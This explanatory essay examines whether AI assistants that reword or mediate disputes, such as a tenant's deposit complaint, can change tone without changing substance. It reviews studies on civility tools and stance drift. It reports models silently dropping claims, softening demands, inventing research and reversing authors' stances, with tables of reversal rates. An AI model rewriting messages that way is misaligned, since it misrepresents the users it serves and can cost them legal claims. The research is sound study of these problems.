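# Can an AI assistant change the tone of a dispute while staying neutral on its substance?

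## What would it mean to change the tone of a dispute but not its substance?

AI assistants built on large language models now take part in disputes between people. Some reword a message before its author sends it, to make it calmer or clearer. Others act as mediators and write to both sides. The audience for such help is large. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that writing and editing made up more than 40% of work-related ChatGPT use in the year to June 2025. Developers of dispute tools typically want to improve how the parties talk without changing what they are arguing about. Whether an assistant can do this depends partly on evidence and partly on where one draws the line between tone and substance.

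The *process* of a dispute is how the parties conduct it, including how polite and clear they are, whether they take turns, and whether they show that they are listening. Its *substance* is what the dispute is about, meaning the claims in the messages, the parties' views, and the terms they settle on. An assistant has *process-only influence* if it changes the process but leaves the substance as it would have been without the assistant.

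*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an early experimental platform for small legal disputes that both reworded parties' messages and helped to mediate. It ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. When a party typed something inflammatory, the platform suggested a rewording, and the party could send it, edit it or keep the original. When talks stalled, a human mediator could have the platform draft a message to both sides. In a third, riskier mode, GPT-4 wrote to the parties directly.

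Rewording one party's message and mediating between both parties carry different duties. An assistant that rewords a tenant's message works for the tenant, and nobody expects it to be fair to the landlord. It fails if it changes what the tenant meant. A mediator, human or AI, speaks to both sides without the power to decide the dispute, and fails if it favors one side. The duties start to overlap when the same product rewords messages for both tenants and landlords, because even a slight tendency to soften one side's letters adds up across thousands of disputes.

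### One message, reworded twice

A tenant who has moved out and not got the deposit back writes to the landlord: "You stole my deposit and you know it." An assistant might offer a firm rewording: "You have kept my deposit without any right to it, and you are aware of that. Please return it." Or it might offer a soft one: "I'm a little confused about my deposit. Could you explain why I haven't received it?"

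| | Original | Firm rewording | Soft rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Hostile | Civil but blunt | Friendly |
| Claim | The landlord took the money wrongfully and knowingly | Nearly the same, without the suggestion of a crime | Only that the money has not arrived |
| Certainty | Complete | Complete | The tenant professes not to know |
| Demand | Implied: give it back | Stated: return it | An explanation |

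Both rewordings are more polite than the original. In the firm one, the tenant still accuses the landlord and asks for the money, but in the soft one the tenant only asks for an explanation. Even the firm rewording required a guess about substance, though a safe one, because the original contains no explicit request and the assistant had to assume that the tenant wants the money rather than, say, an apology.

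The soft rewording drops content that can be worth money to the tenant. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1249* (2025), a tenant can sue for three times the sum wrongfully withheld, but only if the landlord has received a demand for the deposit and notice that the tenant intends to sue, and has then let seven days pass. A request for an explanation is neither a demand nor notice. (The angry original would probably not count as notice either, since it threatens no lawsuit.) The words "and you know it" also matter legally, because a landlord can act in bad faith under the act by keeping an amount that the landlord "knew or should have known" exceeded the damage. A landlord who kept too much but acted reasonably, in good faith and within the rules owes only the excess and court costs. California has a similar rule: a judge may add twice the deposit in damages if the landlord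 kept it in bad faith, as the California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California* explains. An assistant that deletes "you know it" as rudeness therefore removes an allegation that may affect the size of the award, although the tenant can still allege bad faith later in court.

A dispute letter can be courteous without retreating like this. Tenants in Longmont, Colorado can use the City of Longmont's form letter, *Seven Day Notice Regarding Security Deposit* (2026), to dispute particular charges, name a sum, set a seven-day deadline, warn of legal remedies and offer free mediation. The letter contains no rude words or accusation of theft, but its demand is firmer than anything in the angry original.

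GPT-4 did less well in 2023, although Westermann and colleagues had instructed it to "maintain the content" of each message. In one of their examples, a tenant complained of a water leak, wrote "you did nothing", ordered the landlord to fix it and threatened court. The reworded message dropped the charge of doing nothing, changed the order to "it would be great if we could find a solution", and mentioned a lawsuit only as something to consider later. In another, a lender had told a defaulting friend "we are done", but the reworded message proposed talking things over "as friends". A third example, about an overhanging tree, kept more of the blame, but the date on which the writer had told the neighbour about the branches became the date on which the writer noticed them. Westermann and colleagues judged that the model appeared to keep the important elements of the messages, which seems generous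 for the leak and wrong for the loan. We can't tell from a few demonstrations with an old model how often this happens, but they illustrate *leakage*, an unrequested change of substance that results from a change of wording.

The hard word in the tenant's message is "stole", because it is hostile but also makes a claim about what the landlord did. An assistant told to remove hostility will try to remove it first. Philosophers call such words "thick" because they both describe and evaluate, whereas "thin" words such as "bad" evaluate but describe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses "selfish" as a standard case. Calling an act selfish condemns it, but also means that the person put themselves ahead of others. "Stole" likewise condemns the landlord and means that the landlord took something that belonged to someone else with no right to it.

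Philosophers disagree about whether a word's condemnation can be separated from its descriptive content. On one view, the condemnation is only something speakers usually convey with the word, so a neutral paraphrase with the same descriptive content should exist, and an assistant could in principle find it. On a rival view, the two are inseparable and every paraphrase loses something. The deposit case suggests that the assistant's problem remains even if the first view is right. Without the contempt, "stole" still means "kept without any right", which is an accusation because the landlord will insist on having a right to the money. A rough test is to ask what the other side would have to deny. A landlord who answers "I did not steal it" is disputing the claim about entitlement, not the tenant's tone. So most of "stole" belongs to the substance here, and only the contempt belongs to the process.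 An assistant can remove the contempt, but it would change the tenant's case if it also removed the claim that the landlord had no right to the money.

Even the statute's own phrase, "wrongfully withheld", loses a little of the tenant's meaning, because it drops the suggestion of a crime. Many tenants would welcome that correction, but it still changes what they said, and they should get to see it.

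### Message, views, settlement

So far we have considered only changes to the message. The substance of a dispute can also change in what the parties think and in the deal they reach, and an assistant can be neutral on one of these while changing another.

Liu and colleagues split an opinion into a proposition and a *stance*, the position someone takes on that proposition, which they grade on five steps from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". In these terms, a change of tone should leave the message's proposition and stance the same. With the proposition "the landlord had no right to keep the deposit", the tenant's original and the firm rewording both sit at "agree strongly", but the soft one reads as neutral. A rewording could also make the stance stronger. When Liu and colleagues had models write arguments from a given stance and then read the stance back, moderate positions often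 came out as extreme ones. A tenant who only suspects an overcharge could end up making an accusation.

A rewording that keeps every claim intact can still change people's views of the dispute. Suppose the tenant sends the firm rewording, and the landlord, who would have dismissed the original as a rant, reads it, checks the invoices and decides that the tenant has a point. The tenant's opinion may change too. A tenant who sends the soft rewording and gets a friendly reply may come to think of the affair as a misunderstanding.

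The settlement can change while the parties' messages and views stay the same, usually because of a mediator. In one case that Westermann and colleagues gave GPT-4, a borrower had lost his job and the lender wanted a loan of 400 Canadian dollars repaid with interest. GPT-4, as mediator, courteously suggested a repayment plan that might include "re-assessing the interest". It didn't dispute either party's claim, but it treated the interest the lender had asked for as something the lender could give up. Similarly, a mediator in the deposit dispute might kindly propose that the parties split the money. If they agree, the tenant loses half of it, though both parties may still believe they are entirely right.

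Mediators normally propose terms, so it is harder for a mediator than for a rewording assistant to stick to process. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did and, in the same conversations, sent significantly more messages that suggested trade-offs.

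### Three standards of neutrality

"Neutral" can mean several things. Political philosophers have spent decades distinguishing them in arguments over whether a state should stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and their distinctions carry over fairly well. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Alan Patten describes a state that has certain intentions and adopts a policy, which can be expected to have certain effects. Each of these steps can be neutral. Neutrality of intention means that nobody set out to favour a side. Neutrality of treatment means that the policy accommodates each side equally. Neutrality of effect means that neither side ends up better or worse off relative to the other, measured from some suitable baseline. For an assistant in a dispute, these become no intention to steer, equal treatment of both sides, and no effect on the result.

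An assistant might turn everyone's accusations into questions because its designers want calmer conversations, with no intention of favouring tenants or landlords. The tenant's message becomes the soft rewording. The landlord's reply, "You wrecked the flat and I'm keeping every penny", becomes "I was a bit puzzled by the state of the flat. Could you tell me what happened?" The treatment is even, since each party has lost one accusation and one demand. But the landlord has the money, so the two could exchange questions for months while the landlord keeps the deposit and, in Colorado, the seven-day period never starts.

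Patten describes a case with the same structure. A local authority opens a field to any team sport. Everyone has the same right to use it, but there are many softball players and few cricketers, so the cricketers never get a game. To even out the results, the authority would have to do more for cricket. Similarly, the assistant would have to soften landlords' tone more than tenants', so it would no longer treat the two sides equally.

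In other cases too, an assistant can meet some of the standards but not others. It might soften tenants' letters more than landlords' because of some pattern in its training data. That would be unequal treatment, but nobody would have intended it, and it would have no effect on a dispute in which the landlord paid anyway. Or the owner of a rental portal might deliberately set its assistant to defuse complaints, but the bad intention would have no effect if tenants noticed and restored their own words.

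Each standard protects something that a party cares about. Intention matters for trust, because a tenant who learns that the landlord's software supplier tuned the assistant has good reason to distrust even its accurate rewordings. But good intentions are not enough. Patten gives the example of an established church. Legislators may privilege one religion purely for the sake of social stability, with no view on whether it is true, and followers of other religions will still call that taking sides. Effect matters because it determines what happens to the rent money, but almost nothing an assistant does would meet a strict requirement of neutral effect. Suppose the original message would have started a six-month feud, and the firm rewording brings a cheque within the week. The assistant has changed the result without altering a claim, and the tenant is unlikely to object. One can save the standard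 by measuring effect against a different baseline, such as the result the parties would have reached had each understood the other correctly, but nobody can observe that result directly.

Equal treatment is the easiest of the three to check. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no one can fully establish a decision-maker's intent and that consequences are uncertain. But an assistant's changes to two parties' words are visible in the text, and a tester can run the same dispute with the positions swapped and compare the results. Patten prefers this standard for states. It also suits mediation, where human mediators work under a similar ideal. It is not enough for an assistant that rewords one person's messages, because the assistant could treat all its users equally by removing the substance from all their messages, which would misrepresent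 every one of them.

### The objection that no wording is neutral

A sceptic will reply that there is no neutral wording for an assistant to aim at. Fisher and colleagues argue this about politics in general. Moderate views between left and right are themselves positions, and doing nothing tends to favour the stronger side. The deposit example supports this. "I'm a little confused" concedes that there may be an innocent explanation, which is more or less the landlord's case, even though it sounds like the midpoint between "you stole it" and "I was entitled to it". Leaving the angry message alone isn't neutral either, since that favours whichever party writes calmly without help.

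Standards of civility also favor some social groups over others. Carstens and Friess (2024), in *AI Within Online Discussions*, argue that tools for polite, well-reasoned debate reward a style that educated people have practiced more, and that people with little power sometimes need disruptive speech to get attention. They cite evidence that human annotators, whose labels train such tools, more often rate African American English as toxic. A property manager writes deposit letters every month, while a tenant may write only one in a lifetime, and the landlord can see from the anger in it how serious the matter is.

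Much of this is right, and it rules out absolute neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction (2025)* recounts that the philosopher John Rawls thought procedural neutrality, neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect could not all hold together, and that he gave up on neutrality of effect. But some wordings can still be more partial than others. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A standard is useful to the tenant only if it can distinguish the firm rewording, which loses a shade of meaning, from the soft one, which drops the claim.

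Even if nobody can eliminate an assistant's influence, it can still be small, symmetric or declared. To keep it small, someone has to set a numerical limit on drift before testing. Symmetry keeps an assistant from favouring tenants or landlords as a class, but it can leave the party without the money worse off, as the two puzzled correspondents show. Declaring the influence is the easiest of the three. Beside the soft rewording, the assistant could add a line: "This version no longer accuses the landlord or asks for the money back." The tenant could then choose that version knowingly, perhaps because the landlord is also a neighbour. However, Fisher and colleagues caution that labelling a bias does not remove the harm it can do, and a label helps only if the tenant reads it before sending the message.

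## Do people's views move when an assistant suggests more civil wording?

Ideally, a researcher testing whether suggested rewordings change people's opinions would give an assistant to a random half of the people in a real dispute and ask everyone's opinion before and after. If opinions moved equally in both halves, the assistant probably didn't change them. Researchers have had to give up parts of this design. Most have studied strangers arguing about politics, and those who followed real arguments have usually measured people's wording rather than their opinions.

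### Gun laws, October 2022

An early experiment came fairly close to the ideal, except that it used strangers in a single short chat. About a month before ChatGPT came out, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, recruited 1,574 people for online conversations about US gun laws. They paired each person who wanted stricter laws with someone who thought the laws were about right or too strict. In a random set of the chats, only one partner had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model.

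The assistant intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, and then a message in every second turn. It offered three alternatives. One restated the other person's point to show that the writer had understood it. Another affirmed that the other person could legitimately see things differently, with phrases such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue". The third made the message more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. GPT-3 offered alternatives whatever the tone of the message, so it must often have reworded messages that weren't rude. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding *conversational receptiveness*, wording that signals a willingness to engage with the other view, more than the effect of removing insults.

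Argyle and colleagues report that participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggested rewordings, or about two-thirds. Both totals may count each message twice, because the article elsewhere says rewordings replaced 899 messages, exactly half of 1,798, but the share would be the same. The accepted versions contained more positive emotion, acknowledgment, hedging and expressions of agreement than the originals. They stayed on the same topics, though a message can reverse its position without changing topic.

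After the chat, participants answered five questions about *conversation quality*, or whether they felt their partner had understood and respected them. Another four questions measured *democratic reciprocity*, the willingness to grant political opponents in general the same right to express and argue for their views that one wants for oneself. One item was "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation".

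| Compared with unassisted chats | Person whose partner had the assistant | Person who had the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality | About 4 points higher | No clear difference |
| Democratic reciprocity | About 2.5 points higher, rising to about 6 with full treatment | Higher, at close to the partner's level |
| Views on gun laws | No extra change detected | No extra change detected |

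Points are percentage points, and the smaller figures for partners cover every chat with at least one suggestion. It makes sense that only the partner found the conversation better, because the person with the assistant sent the reassurance but received no more of it than anyone else.

Argyle and colleagues planned for each chat to last until the assistant had stepped in four times, or would have done so in an unassisted chat. Only 698 people, or 44%, were in chats that got that far, and the figure of 6 comes from comparing the assisted and unassisted chats within this group. The comparison is fair only if the assistant did not influence who stayed. If hostile people found the suggestions annoying and left, the remaining assisted chats would look friendlier than they should. Argyle and colleagues ran several tests, which supported the assumption that this did not happen.

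Participants answered the same questions about gun laws before and after the chat. Their opinions moved slightly on average, with or without an assistant. As they had predicted, Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that the assistant added to this movement in either partner. A sample of this size could miss a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

Still, the participants had very little exposure to the assistant. If 899 is the right count, the roughly 520 assisted chats averaged fewer than two reworded messages each. It would be surprising if two polite messages from a stranger changed anyone's mind about guns, since most Americans have heard the arguments for years. A landlord who isn't sure whether a stain counts as ordinary wear may be much easier to persuade. Argyle and colleagues also found no trace of the gains in goodwill when they contacted participants again nearly three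 months later. An assistant built into someone's everyday messaging would keep renewing its influence, and a single chat can't show how that would affect opinions.

The result is also hard to apply to private disputes. Democratic reciprocity is an attitude, so the assistant did change people's views, though not their views on gun laws. In a political argument, it is easy to separate opinions of the policy from opinions of the opponent. In the deposit dispute, the tenant's opinion of the landlord is part of the quarrel. A tenant who comes away from a warm exchange believing that the landlord means well has changed their mind about whether the landlord acted in bad faith, and in Colorado that can affect how much money the tenant gets. The goodwill that Argyle and colleagues could count as an improvement in process would therefore often be a change of substance between a tenant and a landlord.

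### Who ends up talking to whom

In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) gave people much more help, from a newer model. They ran 60 sessions in July and August 2025 with 557 people in the United States, about nine per session. In groups of two to four, participants discussed the topic that most divided their session, such as immigration or Covid restrictions. After each of four three-minute rounds, they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

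Participants had no assistant in a third of the sessions. In the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages throughout, which participants could send with a click. Huq and colleagues gave half of these sessions "individual" help, instructing the model to reinforce the user's stance "even if it is divisive". In the other half, which had "relational" help, they told the model to keep to the user's viewpoint while "acknowledging others' points, finding common ground, or using a cooperative tone". Participants took 45% of their messages from GPT-4o with individual help and 37% with relational help, and they sent 96% of the suggestions they used without changing a word.

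Participants changed their recorded stance in only 6.4% of cases. This is weaker evidence of stable opinions than it sounds, because participants could update their answer during the session but didn't have to, and the closing survey asked about their experience and background, not the topic. Huq and colleagues also report one figure for all sessions combined, so it can't show whether either kind of help moved stances more than no help did.

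The make-up of the groups did change. Huq and colleagues measured this with *stance assortativity*, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows how much people share groups with others who think like them. Suppose two people strongly favor a policy and two strongly oppose it. Assortativity is +1 if each pairs up with an ally and −1 if each pairs up with an opponent. A value of 0 means that people mix without regard to stance.

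With no assistant, assortativity stayed level or rose slightly over the rounds. With relational help it fell by 0.135 on average, a statistically significant difference from the unassisted sessions. Individual help made no significant difference to assortativity. The abstract's claim that it increased clustering seems to rest on a separate measure, the distance between groups' average stances, which grew faster with individual help than with none. About a third of participants switched groups after each round whatever help they had, so the assistant affected which groups they joined but not how often they switched.

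Who talks to whom can change the outcome of a dispute even if nobody changes their mind, and a survey of opinions alone would miss this. Suppose ten tenants in a building each have a complaint about the same landlord. If their assistants encourage each of them to find common ground with the landlord, they may settle one by one and never discover that together they could have demanded more. Each tenant would report the same opinion before and after, even though the terms would differ from those they might have won together.

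The reason people mixed more is less clear. Participants could not see one another's stances and had to infer them from the messages, which the relational suggestions sometimes made difficult. Huq and colleagues include one suggestion written for a user who opposed stricter immigration rules, among people who wanted them. It opens with "I think prioritizing children's safety is key" before adding that supporting migrants can enrich the community. Another, for a user with the same stance among like-minded people, is about balancing empathy with "robust safety measures", and I doubt many readers could guess the user's side from it.

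So people may have mixed more because they became more tolerant of disagreement, or because they could no longer see it. Huq and colleagues worry that a positive style "might mask substantive disagreement". An experiment that displayed everyone's stance next to their name could tell these explanations apart.

The assistant also affected who talked most. People with individual help sent up to 38% more messages than people without an assistant, and those with relational help sent up to 20% more. In both kinds of session, the people who relied most on suggestions also sent the most messages. Turn-taking is part of a dispute's process rather than its substance, but if only one side uses the assistant heavily, that side's claims get more attention.

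Newer writing aids don't reliably make a conversation feel better, either. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into five-person discussions with one of four AI aids or none. None of the aids improved participants' opinion of the comments they read, and two of them, an open-ended chatbot and a tool for starting conversations, made it worse. This doesn't directly contradict Argyle and colleagues, because these tools weren't built to convey listening. Participants with AI aids also guessed that around 40% of the others were using AI, compared with 14% in the unassisted groups. In October 2022 hardly anyone would have suspected that a stranger's "I can see you care" came from a machine, and the phrase may have less effect on readers who suspect it did.

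One of the four aids offered ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. When people discussed universal basic income, 51% of the replies they picked agreed, compared with 43% when they discussed cats and dogs. Møller and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to avoid conflict on sensitive topics. If they are right, a menu of replies can lead people to voice more agreement than they feel, even when it also lets them disagree or stay neutral.

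### Help with tone and help with reasoning

Opinions move more clearly when an AI system questions people about their reasons. *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. In the first, on gun regulation tied to mental health, some people talked to a "Socratic" AI that prompted them to spell out the arguments for their position. Others used an AI that helped them regulate their emotions, used one that corrected their grammar, or did a reflective writing task. People with extreme positions moderated their views more after the Socratic dialogue than after any alternative. The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter ID. Extreme participants again became more moderate, and donations across party lines rose.

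Emotional regulation is the closest of these to what a tone assistant does, so the comparison suggests that calming people moves their opinions less than questioning them does. It doesn't show that calming has no effect. Participants reported the same sense of agency in every condition, including the one that shifted opinions most, so people can evidently change their views under an AI system's influence without feeling less in charge. Asking users may therefore fail to reveal whether an assistant is influencing their views.

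The same distinction helps explain the striking figures from Sway, a chat platform for university classes. Cullen and DiBella, who designed it, describe how it works in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement*. Sway pairs students who disagree, and during their chat an AI facilitator called Guide asks challenging questions, points out hidden assumptions and supplies facts. Separately, when a student writes something unconstructive, Sway suggests a rewording meant to keep the core meaning. The student can dismiss the rewording, but Guide then steps in, so students are not quite as free to refuse as participants were in the gun-law chats.

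*Sway* (2026), an overview by Heterodox Academy, the academic association that helped develop the platform, draws on more than 10,000 pairs of opinions from before and after a chat. After one 30-minute conversation, the share of students with extreme positions was 23% lower. Of those who started at an end of the scale, 56% finished with a more moderate view, as did 51.5% on polarizing issues such as abortion and immigration. Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* reports that students' opinions end up about 1.5 points closer together on a 7-point scale.

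Suggested rewordings would be far from neutral if they had caused these changes, but they can hardly have done so. Sway flagged fewer than 0.4% of some 250,000 messages as unconstructive, or roughly a thousand at most, so the great majority of students can never have seen a suggested rewording. Part of the change may not be due to AI at all. The students spent half an hour with a classmate who disagreed with them, and Heterodox Academy reports no comparison group that did so without Guide. Students who started at the end of a scale could also move only toward the middle, so even careless answers to the second survey would look like moderation.

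Guide seems to treat the two sides alike. In a survey of more than 3,500 students, 87% agreed that it showed both sides equal respect. More than 600 politically diverse Americans who read real transcripts saw no bias towards either side, although they did notice bias when researchers had deliberately introduced it. An even-handed facilitator can still help to move both students' views towards the middle. That may be the aim of a critical thinking class, but a tenant who asked only for help with wording would not expect it to soften their opinion of the case.

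### Comment sections and onlookers

Field evidence comes mostly from news sites and social media, where researchers can observe real arguments on a huge scale but rarely know what the participants think. In *The AI Referee*, Kernell and Noh (2026) analyzed more than 39 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest online news source. They compared the share of uncivil comments before and after each of two automated interventions that Naver introduced to flag incivility. The share fell significantly both times, whether or not users had been uncivil before. The number of comments and commenters dropped after the first intervention but rose after the second.

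This is good evidence that automated tools can change the tone of real discussions, though other events around the same dates could account for some of the drop. It is almost no evidence about views, because counts of uncivil comments don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The swings in participation could also shift the balance of opinion on the page without changing anyone's views, if the people who stop commenting lean to one side.

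Moderation can also remove substance more bluntly than rewording does. Lee's *Naver Uses AI to Analyze Sentence Context and Prevent Malicious Comments* describes a 2020 upgrade that extended Naver's comment filter, Cleanbot, from swear words to insults that contain none. Cleanbot hides the offending comment, so if someone calls a politician a thief, the accusation disappears along with the insult. An assistant that rewords the comment could keep the accusation.

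*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares political posts that people wrote with ChatGPT's help and posts that they wrote alone. The assisted posts had less hostility between the camps but more polarized political content. Assisted replies tended to take on the slant of the post they answered rather than the writer's usual slant. The writers' private opinions may not have changed, but the findings suggest that the reassuring result on gun laws, which concerned opinions in a short supervised chat, can't be assumed to hold for what people say in public.

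An AI system can steer an argument without editing anyone's message. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, showed people AI-written summaries in simulated discussion threads. Their comments improved in quality but also became closer in meaning to the summaries, and people engaged less with the threads. An opinion survey alone would not show that participants had started to argue in the summary's terms.

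Most people in a comment section only read, and tone affects them too. *The Causal Effects of Political Incivility in Social Media Discussions* describes an experiment in which participants used a social media feed where GPT-4 played the other users. Those with an uncivil feed felt less comfortable sharing their views and were less likely to comment on political posts, although they wrote more posts of their own. A more civil feed might therefore bring in people who would otherwise have kept quiet, and so change which opinions others read.

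t'Serstevens, Oschatz and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Civility on Online Social Networks with Large Language Models*, bring onlookers into the study of rewording itself. They use AI paraphrases that aim to reduce incivility while preserving the disagreement, and they examine the effects both on the people in a simulated debate and on outside observers who come across it. The observers are an important addition. An author sees the original and the paraphrase side by side and can reject a version that gives too much away, whereas an onlooker sees only what the author sent. Private disputes have onlookers too. If the deposit case goes to court, the judge will read the tenant's letter as the assistant left it, and may take "I'm a little confused about my deposit" to be what the tenant thought at the time.

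## Does a reworded message still state its author's position?

If a rewording changes the position stated in the tenant's message, the landlord will respond to a position the tenant never took, even if neither of them has changed their mind. Researchers can look for such changes by comparing texts people wrote with a model's rewrites of them, without recruiting anyone who is in a dispute.

### Nine models, thirteen topics

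In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism and nuclear energy. They used Twitter posts and single-sentence arguments from the web that earlier researchers had labeled as for or against. Nine models from five families rewrote the Twitter posts and turned the arguments into posts. A standing instruction told each model to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". For the Twitter posts, three separate requests asked the model to improve the post, make it more engaging, or write a more polished version. Each model answered each request five times, producing 15 rewrites of each post.

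To score stance, Tsirtsis and colleagues built five classifiers per topic. Each uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. The classifier averages the numbers for all the human texts labeled "in favor", does the same for those labeled "against", and checks which average a new text is closer to. This gives a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). The final score averages all five, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers.

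The bias of a rewrite is its score minus the original's score. If a post against gun control scores 0.20 and its rewrite 0.35, the bias is +0.15. Tsirtsis and colleagues averaged this figure over equal numbers of posts from each side, up to 200 per side. If a model garbled posts at random, the shifts would roughly cancel, leaving an average close to zero. An average clearly above or below zero indicates *directional bias*, which is leakage that pushes texts towards the same side on average, whoever wrote them.

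They found directional bias in all nine models. Google's Gemma 3 12B, the model they analyze in most detail, significantly shifted the Twitter posts on all six topics, against atheism and in favor of the other five. The other models mostly leaned the same way, though the bias was not statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* lists gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism among the positions the models favored, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

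Gemma made posts more favorable to both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so the changes may not reflect the left-wing slant they first suggest. A tendency to sound positive about whatever a post mentions would explain both results. It could also explain the result on atheism, even though the same models gave favorable answers about atheism when asked directly. Posts about atheism tend to mention God or Jesus, and making those mentions more positive makes the post favor religion. However, this guess doesn't fit the death penalty result well.

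One published example began as the sarcastic post "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING. #climatechangehoax". Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, turned it into an announcement that "new research shows Arctic ice thinning even in summer", with the hashtag "#ClimateAction". The score rose from 0.207 to 0.974. The model took the sarcasm literally, replaced the hashtag that revealed it, and invented the research.

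### Rewrites that changed sides

That example doesn't count towards the averages above. Tsirtsis and colleagues reasoned that people would be unlikely to share a post that contradicted them, so their main analysis left out every rewrite that the classifiers placed on the opposite side from the original. This exclusion removes the worst leakage from the main result. The assumption behind it is fair for authors who read carefully, but it may be optimistic, since participants in Huq and colleagues' discussions rarely edited the suggestions they used.

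Tsirtsis and colleagues report the reversals separately. The table gives the share of rewrites that reversed the author's position for Gemma 3 12B and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model of the nine.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | Luna: for to against | Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
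| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Marijuana legalization | 1.3% | 26.0% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

The figures for gun control, marijuana and the death penalty come from turning arguments into posts, and the rest from improving posts. According to the classifiers, when Gemma was asked to improve posts about feminism, it turned opponents' posts into feminist ones three times in five, but supporters' posts into anti-feminist ones less than once in 200. Luna reversed far fewer posts, but on most topics its reversals mostly favored the same side as Gemma's. The exception was atheism, where Luna's few reversals went slightly more often in atheism's favor.

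When Tsirtsis and colleagues added the reversals back, the overall pattern stayed the same. Since most reversals go in the direction of the bias, leaving them out probably makes the average bias look smaller than it is. The main analysis of Gemma's rewrites of posts by opponents of feminism covers only the two-fifths that stayed on the author's side.

### How far to trust the scores

Some of the apparent reversals must be harmless rewrites that the classifiers mislabeled. The combined classifiers were right about 82% to 93% of the time, depending on the topic, and they did worst on feminism and gun control, where the reversals were among the most lopsided. The analysis started only from posts that the classifiers had labeled correctly, so any error would be in how they labeled the rewrite. But errors equally common on both sides couldn't produce 61% in one direction and 0.4% in the other.

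Classifier errors that lean one way are a particular worry when the question is about tone. Suppose that people who attacked feminism on Twitter were mostly rude about it. The average "against" text would then be rude. A rewrite that kept the objection but dropped the rudeness would be further from that average, and the classifiers would record the change of tone as a change of stance.

Two results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The bias also appeared with the web arguments, which are probably less abusive than tweets. And when Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to hold conservative views, its bias in favor of abortion weakened and even reversed, so politics does affect the scores. People reading the rewrites could settle the question, and Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest involving them in future work.

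The instructions may also have encouraged leakage. The models had to write two or three sentences, so they had to lengthen one-line posts, and asking for something "more engaging" invites embellishment. An assistant that had to keep to the original length might add less.

Eight of the nine models were open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The larger versions of Llama and Gemma reversed fewer anti-feminist posts than the smaller ones (42% instead of 52% for Llama, and 51% instead of 61% for Gemma), but the larger Qwen model reversed more than the smaller one (36% instead of 30%). The strongest current models may well do better than these, but Luna's 19% suggests that the problem isn't confined to small open models.

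### Five kinds of leakage

A stance score shows which way a text's stance shifted but not what changed in the text. An assistant could change the substance of the tenant's original message, "You stole my deposit and you know it", in at least five ways.

| Kind of leakage | Possible rewording |
|---|---|
| Dropped claim | "You still have my deposit." |
| Changed certainty | "I feel you may have kept my deposit unfairly, and you may know it." |
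| Added reason | "You took my deposit, though I left the flat spotless, and you know it." |
| Replaced loaded term | "You withheld my deposit and you know it." |
| Reversed stance | "I understand why you had to keep my deposit." |

The soft rewording, "I'm a little confused about my deposit", combines the first two kinds of change. An added reason may be the most dangerous kind, though it can seem like a favor to the author. The tenant never claimed that the flat was spotless, and a landlord with a photograph of the dirty oven can now show that this claim in the letter is false. Using "withheld" alone drops the claim about who had a right to the money, though replacing a term looks like the most innocent change. A reversed stance is the easiest change to spot in a one-line message, but it is harder to spot in a long one.

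Models can make several of these changes even when the request is very narrow. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared models' edits with university students' own revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and each revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting the grammar.

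Measured with embeddings, the students' revisions were small and went in various directions. The models' revisions were larger and all went in much the same direction, so the essays became more alike. Claude Haiku changed the essays least of the three models, but in a general revision it still changed the mix of words about twice as much as the students did.

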